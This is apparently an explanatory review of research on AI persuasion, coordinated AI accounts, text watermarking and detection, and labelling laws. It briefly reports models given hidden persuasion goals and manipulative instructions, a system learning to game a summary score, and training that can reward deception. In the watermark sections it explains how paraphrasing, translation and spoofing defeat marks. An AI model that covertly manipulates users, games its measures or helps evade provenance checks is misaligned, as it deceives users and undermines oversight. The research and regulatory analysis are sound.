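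Much of the advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The comparison at human length matters because real text conversations often consist of short messages. A chatbot that answered every comment on a social network with 300 words would probably lose many readers and might reveal that it was a machine.

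### Manipulation and persuasion

A message can change people's minds by giving them reasons or by bypassing their ability to weigh reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call the bypassing "manipulation" and include in it playing on fear and misrepresenting information. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model or read one-sided information cards about it.

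The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, and in half of the experimental conditions it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques. In the conversations about policy, another language model detected such techniques in 30.3% of replies with these instructions and 8.8% without them. Still, both versions were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy, and both were more effective than the cards.

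The chatbot had its strongest effects on investment decisions and its weakest on health, where people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to become more convinced than people who read the cards. Results also differed between India and the two Western countries, so an English-language test on Americans may be a poor guide to how users elsewhere respond.

Some techniques may backfire. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting its argument. Still, counting manipulative phrases in a chatbot's output is a poor way to estimate how many people it will influence. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is harmful even when it fails, because it does not respect a person's ability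 to decide. On that view, the 8.8% figure is a problem even if no one's opinion changes.

### Whether people act on what they read

Fewer experiments have measured what people do after talking to a chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to another website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Participants were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

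Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a combination of all the strategies. The conversations mainly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures they gained came mainly from existing supporters.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. The difference between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters is more informative. A propagandist might achieve more by prompting existing believers to act than by converting anyone, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this effect.

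Giving money is a somewhat bigger commitment than signing a petition. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Still, signing a petition or making a small donation is a much smaller commitment than refusing a vaccine or joining a riot. The requests were also for ordinary political and charitable acts, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people do after believing a false story.

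### Why a paid survey may exaggerate the effect

Almost all of these experiments paid people to have a conversation or read something. In the 2025 experiments, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so many evidently found the discussion interesting. But they had already agreed to spend time on a survey, unlike someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday.

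Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for eight weeks. After four weeks, they gave some participants' chatbots a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

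The table gives effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. In this experiment, one standard deviation was between 1.3 and 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
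| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

Basic income rarely came up, even though the researchers had picked a subject with links to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the modified chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

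The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for the people it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier habits gave the chatbot the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument.

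The timing also makes the gap look larger. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a participant might have seen the hidden argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as it did in the 2025 experiments, between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is about four times the effect of hidden persuasion rather than ten times.

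Velez and colleagues probably made hidden persuasion easier by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week and by choosing an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. But participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers changed only the system prompt, not the model's training, which may have made persuasion harder. A company that pushed more aggressively might persuade more people, but it would be easier to catch. Even with the experiment's restrained approach, participants rated the modified chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

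Data from a commercial chatbot also suggest that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade voters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, which would be about 25 conversations. Even a small share of a very popular service's users can be many people, but they are probably the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

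### The sceptical case and the elections of 2024 to 2026

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Their main reason was that demand and attention limit false news more than supply does. The web already contains far more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most people show little interest in them. The minority who seek them out can find plenty without AI, so additional articles will mostly go unread. Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that better writing or personalised messages would make much difference.

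One early warning came from *Artificial Influence* (2023), which argued that if AI systems could persuade millions of people directly, they could quickly cause mass changes of opinion. It argued that such systems would be most effective if they had personal relationships with their users.

The evidence so far supports the sceptics on reach. The documented operations produced plenty of text but generally found small audiences, and the hidden persuasion experiment struggled to get its message in front of people who were using the chatbot every week. The small benefit of personalisation in the largest experiments also supports them. They were less right about quality. A chatbot can answer each reader's objections and is more persuasive than an article or an expert human, which was hard to foresee when the debate was about fake news sites.

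The argument from demand is also limited because it covers only people who want false news, or at least choose to read it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a story is true wants to avoid being misled, but the chatbot may repeat the falsehood in its answer even if demand for fake news is weak.

Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an opinion article for the newsletter Transformer, that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future. Simon is more worried about a slow loss of trust in institutions. Experiments on people's opinions of candidates give some support to the claim about elections. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, models that tried to improve opinions of a national candidate succeeded only with people who had initially opposed that candidate, and had the least effect in the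 highly polarised United States.

The results of the elections held from 2024 to 2026 cannot settle the question by themselves, because nobody can rerun an election without the machine-written messages, and a close result has many possible causes. It is still possible to calculate how many people a campaign would have to reach. Suppose a candidate loses by half a percentage point, so the result would be a tie if a quarter of a point of the vote switched sides. If hidden persuasion moves votes by 1 point, as Velez and colleagues estimated for basic income, a quarter of all voters would have to use the manipulated chatbot. If the effect is 21 points, about 1.2% of voters would need to have one open conversation.

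Both figures are probably too low for a real election, because opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about basic income. The estimate of 1 point is also so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. But the second figure shows why the sceptical case depends so heavily on attention. An open conversation persuades well enough to matter in a close race, but it is hard to get voters to have one with a chatbot campaigning for a candidate.

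### Coordinated AI accounts

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and work towards a shared goal. Each account could write in its own voice and join discussions at different times. Together they could make an opinion look popular and expose people to it who weren't seeking out propaganda. Because each post would look ordinary, an investigator would have to study the accounts' behaviour as a group, often without access to the platform's data.

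Olejnik and colleagues built a simulated social network with up to 100,000 artificial users to study such campaigns. A post can affect a simulated user only after it becomes visible to that user and the user encounters it. A language model then assesses the post, and a fixed rule determines whether the user's beliefs change. This design keeps production, exposure and persuasion separate. Because the researchers chose the rule for belief change themselves, they do not present the results as an estimate of how real people would respond.

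The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 was much cruder. It apparently included fake accounts posing as ordinary users, but they mainly posted the institute's articles, which is hardly how a normal person behaves. Convincing swarms may still be difficult to run, or investigators may find the clumsy ones first. Platforms could help distinguish these possibilities by letting outside researchers examine which accounts act together and how many real users see their posts.

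### Harm from abusive text

Toxic text can hurt someone without persuading anybody, so the experiments on persuasion provide almost no evidence about that harm. The studies of toxic output described earlier don't measure it either, because they scored what models wrote and did not follow the people who read it. Even Perspective's scores are based on raters' guesses about how other people would react. A chatbot's toxicity rate therefore measures possible exposure to abuse rather than the harm it causes.

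Machine-written abuse is likely to do some harm. If a user has a chatbot write a hundred abusive messages and sends them to a rival, the rival receives the same words a human bully might have written and may never learn that a machine produced them. Findings on human harassment should apply fairly directly here. It is less clear how far they apply when the reader knows the abuse came from a chatbot. An insult may hurt less without a person's contempt behind it, or more if the user had confided in the chatbot for months. Grok's antisemitic posts also differed because they were public, and other people could read them as encouragement.

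An experiment that exposed vulnerable people to sustained abuse would be difficult to justify. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm, so their own study used invented supplements and small sums of money. Researchers could instead follow people who have already encountered such abuse and compare them with similar people who have not, looking at their wellbeing and willingness to take part in discussions before and afterwards. They would still have to separate the effect of the machine-written abuse from that of the human hostility that often surrounds it.

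## Marking and detecting machine-written text

Readers cannot reliably recognise machine-written text, so a newspaper or social network that wants to identify it needs software. A developer can put a watermark in the wording while the model generates it. Others can train a detector on examples of human and machine writing. A program that creates a file can also attach a signed record of the file's origin. These methods provide evidence of where a text came from, but not of whether it is true.

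### The green-list watermark

A watermark makes a language model's word choices follow a secret pattern, which is possible because the model often has several good words to choose from. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed an influential version. Before the model picks a token, software uses a formula to turn the previous token into a seemingly random number. The same token always gives the same number, but nobody can predict it without knowing the formula. The number determines which half of the vocabulary is "green" for the next position, and the other half is "red". For example, the word "grey" might be green after "was" and red after "and".

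In the strictest version, the model never picks a red token. This makes the watermark easy to detect but the writing worse, because the model could not continue "Barack" with "Obama" if "Obama" happened to be red. A softer version multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With a factor of 7.4, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in one test, a green token competing with an equally likely red one goes from 50% to 88%. The effect is much smaller when one token is almost certain. If "Obama" is red but had a probability of 99%, it still has a probability of at least 93%.

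Detecting the watermark doesn't require the model. Anyone who knows the formula can work out the green list at each position, count the green tokens, and calculate how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (number of green tokens − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and g is the green share of the vocabulary. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about as many green tokens as chance predicts. For a text of 200 tokens with g = 0.5, that is 100 green tokens, and the denominator is √50, or about 7.07. If the text contains 130 green tokens, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2.

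Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 human texts out of 100,000. The risk is small for one student's essay, but a platform that checked 10 million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 300.

In a trial on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from a small open model, the method detected 98.4% of the texts, which contained 159.5 green tokens on average. Most of the texts it missed were highly predictable, typically because the model was reproducing a human text it had memorised. Repetition can cause the opposite error, where human writing is flagged as machine-written. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a journalist who writes the name forty times gets forty green words from one coincidence, so a well-designed detector counts each pair of words only once.

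*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a follow-up from the same year, describes a variation in which several preceding tokens determine the list. This should make the lists harder for outsiders to reconstruct, but editing a single word changes the list at several later positions.

### How SynthID-Text differs

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, another watermark, which Google's Gemini chatbot uses. It replaces the green list with a tournament. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and gives each a score of 0 or 1, which depends on a secret key and the four preceding tokens. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. It then pairs the winners and compares them using new scores,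 repeating this until one token is left.

A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates, so a practical version calculates the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly. To detect the watermark, software averages the scores of all the tokens in a text. The average should be close to 0.5 in human writing and is usually higher in watermarked text.

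The tournament's advantage is that it keeps the model's word probabilities the same on average, so it doesn't favour rare words. Suppose only two words can come next, with probabilities of 10% and 90%. Averaged over all possible lists, the green-list method with a factor of 7.4 would pick the rarer word about 17% of the time. Averaged over all possible scores, the tournament would still pick it 10% of the time, even though each individual choice depends on the key.

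Google ran a live trial to test whether users noticed a difference in quality between watermarked and unwatermarked text. It sent some Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared ratings across about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, neither of which was statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that the watermark didn't annoy users, but it did not measure how often anyone could detect the watermark.

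Dathathri and colleagues measured detection separately, on smaller open models. SynthID-Text's watermark was easier to detect than those of the best comparable methods in texts of the same length. But some of the main comparisons allowed a false positive rate of 1%, about 300 times the rate in the green-list test. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag 100,000 of the platform's 10 million human-written texts.

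### Short texts, rewriting and unmarked models

A watermark is a statistical pattern, so detecting it requires enough text, and rewriting weakens it. The table shows the green-list formula's results when 80% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green. The last column shows the results after someone has rewritten the text so that only 30% of the original word pairs remain and half of the new pairs are green.

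| Length in tokens | z before rewriting | z after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

With a threshold of 4, the test misses the shortest text even before anyone edits it. Rewriting hides the watermark in a text of 200 tokens but not in one of 1,000. Light editing hides it much less effectively. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that someone who knew the watermark's token lists and changed 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way would still leave a z-score of about 6.3 in a strictly watermarked text. A propagandist can avoid that work by having an unmarked model paraphrase the whole text. Translating it with such a model damages the watermark even more, because translation replaces every word.

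These limits matter for influence operations, which often use short posts and comments. An investigator could combine many posts from one account to get enough text, but would first have to suspect that account.

An even simpler way to avoid a watermark is to run an open-weight model without the watermarking step, just as people can remove such a model's other safeguards. Each company also has its own key, so Google's detector cannot rule out that Claude wrote a text. Dathathri and colleagues also warn of spoofing, in which an attacker learns enough about a watermark to add it to text the model did not write. This could make a genuine document look machine-written. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identification.

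### Claude's watermark and an outside audit

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in 2026. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all current models and many older ones. Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview, to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested whether an outsider without the key could confirm the watermark. He or she asked a model to write a string of digits and then choose one of four words, usually fruits. SynthID-Text depends on the preceding tokens, so a watermark should make the choice of word change with the digits. Claude Fable 5.1 showed no such effect in any of the first ten configurations, although Anthropic said the model was watermarked.

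One possible reason is that SynthID-Text stops watermarking when the same few tokens come up again, to avoid repetitive prose. If Claude's version also counts tokens in the user's prompt, copying digits from the prompt would switch the watermark off in the part of the output used for the test. Desyatirikov showed that this could happen with an open model but could not check whether it happened with Claude.

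A redesigned test found that Fable's choices changed with the digits, while those of two other Claude models, which Anthropic had not yet watermarked, did not. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model without a watermark showed an effect of the same size. After Anthropic watermarked the two other Claude models, one of them showed a similar effect, with no refusals.

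This later result makes it likely that the test was detecting a real watermark. But getting this result took thousands of requests, and the method cannot show whether a particular article came from Claude. For now, a regulator who wants to check a company's watermark depends mostly on the company's own detector.

### Detectors and false accusations

A detector trained on examples doesn't need a key or any help from the developer. Some detectors are classifiers that learn the differences between human and machine writing, while others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Grover, a news-writing model from 2019, was the best detector of its own articles in its creators' tests. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly" as one habit such software can detect.

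Detectors can mistake human writing for a machine's. Someone writing in a second language, for example, may use common words and simple sentences that a language model can easily predict. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL English test, taken from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the essays as machine-written, but they made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

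OpenAI's 2023 detector caught only 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The company withdrew it within six months of its release.

Commercial detectors have improved considerably since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on texts of different types and lengths. The best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on very short passages and on text altered by "humanizer" tools, which rewrite machine text to evade detectors. It was the only one that kept false positives to 0.5% or less without missing many machine-written texts.

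These results make it outdated to dismiss all detectors, but they don't justify punishing someone based on a score alone. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays at a false positive rate of 0.5% would accuse 50 innocent students. The error rate can also be low on average but much higher for one group, as it was when toxicity classifiers misclassified African American English. Any university that uses a detector should know its error rate for second-language writers in particular. Detectors also need regular retraining, since the differences between human and machine text may shrink as models improve.

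A watermark avoids part of this problem, because a person's vocabulary is unrelated to the secret key. A student who writes plain English has the same small risk of a false alarm as anyone else. But a student who writes an essay in Mandarin and has Claude translate it will get a watermarked text, because Claude chose every English word. A teacher who correctly detected the watermark could still wrongly conclude that Claude had written the essay.

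### Signed records of origin

A signed record is more precise than a watermark, but it is attached to the file rather than the words. The program that makes the file adds a note about how it was made, then signs the contents with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the signed contents have changed. The main standard is C2PA, which camera manufacturers and photo-editing software also use.

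Claude attaches signed records of origin to images and other supported files. Copying a paragraph from a file into a social media post leaves the record behind, and taking a screenshot or converting the file can also remove it. Signed records can therefore help an honest publisher prove where a document came from, but they are of little use against someone who wants to hide its origin.

### The EU's rules for text

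Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to do so, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Providers must also make the marks detectable.

The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the AI companies that signed. Its published list of providers does not include xAI or DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

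Ordinary text cannot carry a signed record, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires only a watermark. The code exempts very short text and explicitly requires a watermark in text longer than 200 tokens, though it acknowledges that watermarks may be less reliable near that length than in much longer text. Most social media posts, the kind of text that influence operations have used most, are shorter than 200 tokens, so the rule is least useful for them.

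The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 also exempt source code, translations, grammar corrections and minor changes of style from marking. Summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July but said they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

Companies' marking practices do not match these exemptions exactly. Claude's translations carry a watermark although the guidelines do not require one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press officer who uses Claude to clean up or translate a human-written press release could give it an AI mark. The risk is real for translation but smaller for proofreading, where, according to Anthropic, a few corrected words may be too little to detect.

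Ordinary readers may not be able to check text for marks themselves. The guidelines say that people who may see the content should be able to detect marks, but the code lets providers restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts. This restriction makes it harder for propagandists to keep rewriting and testing text until the mark disappears, but it also means that someone who doubts a news article has to ask a fact-checker or journalist to run the test.

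A separate part of Article 50 requires people who publish machine-written text professionally to label it visibly if it informs the public on matters of public interest. The exception is text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, public interest is a broad category under the guidelines and includes politics, justice, public health and consumer safety. A cursory check doesn't count as review, and text loses the exemption if AI substantially changes it after the review.

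The exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose editor has checked a machine-written draft. But it depends on who reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it, not on whether it is true. A partisan site whose editor reads and approves every false story could argue that it needs no label, and the operators of fake accounts are unlikely to label their posts whatever the law requires.

### California and China

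California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to mark images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text. California's legislature postponed the act's start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

China's labelling rules for generated text, in force since 1 September 2025, are the most extensive. A service that generates text must add a visible notice or symbol at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, or display a notice beside the text. It must also put a hidden label containing the provider's name or code in the metadata of files. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. A user can ask for text without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months.

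Chinese platforms must also check files for hidden labels and tell readers when a post is machine-made. If there is no hidden label but the user says AI produced the post, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only signs of AI, it calls the post suspected AI content. Unlike the EU's rules, these requirements give ordinary readers a visible warning about much everyday text. They also make platforms guess, which risks false accusations, as any detector does.

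### What labels do to trust

A label shows a text's origin, not whether it is false. An accurate flood warning that a model wrote from official data would carry a label, but a lie written by a person would not. In its guidelines, the European Commission similarly states that a mark should not influence a decision about whether content is illegal.

A general AI label can reduce trust in accurate news. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

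Labeling a message as AI-written may do little to make it less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans machine-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

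The two results are compatible. A headline gives readers little to judge except its source, while a message that gives reasons also lets them consider the argument. If that explanation is right, labels would reduce trust in short, accurate news items but do little to protect readers from well-argued propaganda.

More specific labels might avoid some of the distrust, which Altay and Gilardi traced to an assumption that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. A label could state that a reporter wrote the article and a model translated it. A publisher can supply that information, but a watermark cannot, because it does not distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

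## Why these are called ethical problems and not performance problems

A base model that continues a racist thread with a racist reply has predicted the text well. A chat model that writes a persuasive report of an invented riot has done what the user asked. People who call these outputs ethical problems mean that success of this kind doesn't make the output acceptable. Their argument has four steps:

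1. A model's performance is how well it predicts text or carries out a request.
2. A toxic continuation can be the best prediction, and a convincing false article can be exactly what the user wanted.
3. The harm often falls on people whom these measures leave out, such as the group that a text insults or the readers of the false article.
4. Better performance therefore doesn't remove the harm by itself, and it can increase it.

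A developer can make a model both more capable and less harmful, but has to work on the harm separately.

### Better prediction, same toxicity

Training a model to predict text doesn't discourage abuse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that 40% of replies in a certain kind of heated thread are abusive, and that the model only has to predict whether the next reply is abusive or harmless. If it gives abuse a probability of 40%, its average penalty in pretraining is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6, or about 0.67. If it gives abuse a probability of only 4%, the average penalty is about 1.31, roughly twice as high, even though the model is ten times less likely to be abusive.

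DeepMind's Chinchilla predicted text better than earlier models but was no less toxic. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes how researchers trained this 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, when most large models had used about 300 billion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an older and larger DeepMind model, on nearly every test. The researchers then generated 25,000 texts without a prompt and concluded that toxicity was "largely independent of the model quality", where quality means how well a model predicts text. One likely reason is that a model learns roughly how common toxic text is early in training, and later improvements come from learning other things.

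The comparison involved only two large models, and unprompted text may not be a good guide to how a model responds to a hostile user. The researchers also write in their conclusion that Chinchilla seems less affected by bias and toxicity than Gopher. Their result is fair evidence that better prediction doesn't remove toxicity, but it doesn't show that it makes toxicity worse.

A model that gets better at writing news also gets better at writing fake news, so better performance can increase harm. In OpenAI's 2020 test, readers found the largest model's news articles much harder to recognise as machine-written than the smallest model's. Weidinger and colleagues also cite a 2021 test in which larger models did worse than smaller ones at avoiding false claims. That finding is less general because it concerned early models, and developers can train later ones to be more accurate.

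### Who benefits and who bears the cost

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that the risks and benefits of language technology "do not accrue to the same people". As a first example, they ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds similar models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

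Abusive text similarly harms people other than the user. A user who asks for text attacking immigrants may be delighted with the result, but the immigrants who read it had no part in the conversation. Bender and colleagues also list harms to other readers, who may absorb a stereotype and then discriminate against somebody, and to any person or organisation that readers mistake for the source.

User ratings of a language model's output leave out harm to people other than the user. For example, a politician falsely accused of bribery in a generated article doesn't get to rate it. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and the usual example is a factory's smoke, which doesn't appear in its production figures.

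Average scores can also hide harm to some users. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly for the 95% of its users who write in English and 70% for the rest, an overall accuracy of 89%. An update raises accuracy to 92% for the English writers and lowers it to 50% for the others. Overall accuracy rises to 89.9%, even though the chatbot now misinforms the smaller group half the time.

Weidinger and colleagues list areas of risk from language models and link each to a mechanism. They attribute toxic and discriminatory output to a model "accurately reflecting natural speech", including its unjust and oppressive tendencies, and malicious use to people who intend harm. Only their mechanism for misinformation, in which a model gives false or poor-quality statements a high probability, resembles an ordinary malfunction. *The AI risk repository* (2024) later used an updated version of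 their list as its starting framework, partly because researchers cited it so often.

The harms they list also differ in kind. Toxic and biased text can cause justified offence, misrepresent a group, or keep someone from getting a job if an employer uses the model to screen applicants. False text can deceive a reader, lead to physical or financial harm, and weaken trust in shared information. Some of these harms can't be seen in any single output. If a story generator never makes a woman the villain, each story may be good on its own, and the stereotype becomes visible only to someone who reads many of them.

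### False answers to honest questions

The distinction between ethics and performance is weakest when a chatbot misinforms a user who wants the truth. If a chatbot confirms that a petition is genuine when nobody signed it, it has failed at its task, and making it more accurate would both improve its performance and reduce the harm. A critic can reasonably say that calling this problem "ethical" adds little.

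Calling false answers an ethical problem, and not just a performance problem, adds something because a chatbot's accuracy changes how people use it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time, since people will rely on it more. Suppose 1,000 people ask each model a question. The less accurate model gives 500 wrong answers, and if 1% of its users act without checking, five people act on a false answer. The more accurate model gives ten wrong answers, but if 90% of its users act without checking, nine people act on a false answer.

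The better model's errors are fifty times rarer, so it misleads more people only if unchecked use grows more than fiftyfold. That could happen if people who first tried the chatbot as a novelty began using it every day, but Weidinger and colleagues only raise this as a possibility and have not measured it. The better model also gives 990 correct answers, which may well be worth the additional harm. Still, a developer whose users have stopped checking the chatbot's answers has a stronger reason to make it express doubt when the evidence is poor.

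Fluent writing can also conceal an error. Bender and colleagues describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. A garbled sentence might have warned readers that the translation was wrong.

A factually correct answer can still be the wrong one to give. Weidinger and colleagues use the example of someone who asks about ways to end their life. An accurate reply would pass a test of factual knowledge but miss the chance to direct the person to help.

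### Harmlessness as a training target

An engineer might reply that developers can include harmlessness in their definition of performance, as preference training already does, so that toxic output becomes a defect like any other. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar view. It traces accidental harm to misspecification, a gap between what a designer intended and what they built. For example, a designer who wants a helpful assistant may train a model on web pages full of bias and error and reward it for predicting the next word. The paper compares this to the management mistake of rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

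This explains unrequested toxicity well and gives developers something to fix, but it assumes that the designer intended the right thing. Kenton and colleagues define the goal as a system that behaves "in accordance with what a human wants", and point out that the human could be an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity. "Wants" could refer to people's instructions, the preferences they would have if they were better informed, their wellbeing, or the values of their society.

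A model that writes fake news for a propagandist is working properly if the goal is to follow the user's instructions, but it is defective if the goal is to respect society's values. Kenton and colleagues don't have to choose between these standards in such a case because their paper leaves out malicious use, but a company that releases a chatbot does.

Once developers have chosen a goal, they need a way to measure it, and a model can learn to satisfy the measure without achieving the goal. Kenton and colleagues cite a system that learned to summarise text by maximising a score meant to predict human judgments, until its summaries scored highly but people rated them poorly. A model trained for harmlessness can fail similarly if it learns to avoid certain words or subjects instead of avoiding harm.

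Training can even reward deception. Kenton and colleagues call a false statement deceptive if the listener's response benefits the system, for instance through a higher reward in training, whether or not the system intends to deceive. If raters prefer confident answers and cannot check them, a model can learn to deceive while its measured performance improves.

Harmlessness can be a performance target, and treating it as one has made chat models much less toxic. But no training method can determine whose complaints should count, or how many harmless requests a developer should refuse to block one harmful answer. Weidinger and colleagues call the choice of an acceptable threshold a political question, because people disagree about the answer and about who should help decide it.

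### Whether words can do harm without a speaker

When one person insults another, part of the wrong usually lies in what the speaker meant. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model means nothing by its output, because it combines patterns from its training data with no intention to communicate and no idea of the reader's state of mind. They call it a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people automatically imagine an author behind any text.

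This description fits the models of 2020 better than current ones, which can solve problems that seem to require much more than combining familiar phrases. But the ethical argument doesn't depend on the description. If a model did mean its insults, they would hurt at least as much, and the model itself might also be to blame. Bender and colleagues' more lasting point is that a model's text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it.

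Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how speech harms people, and they differ in how much they require of a speaker. One tradition starts from J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), which distinguishes the words someone says from the act they perform in saying them ("illocution") and the effects that follow ("perlocution"). For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt.

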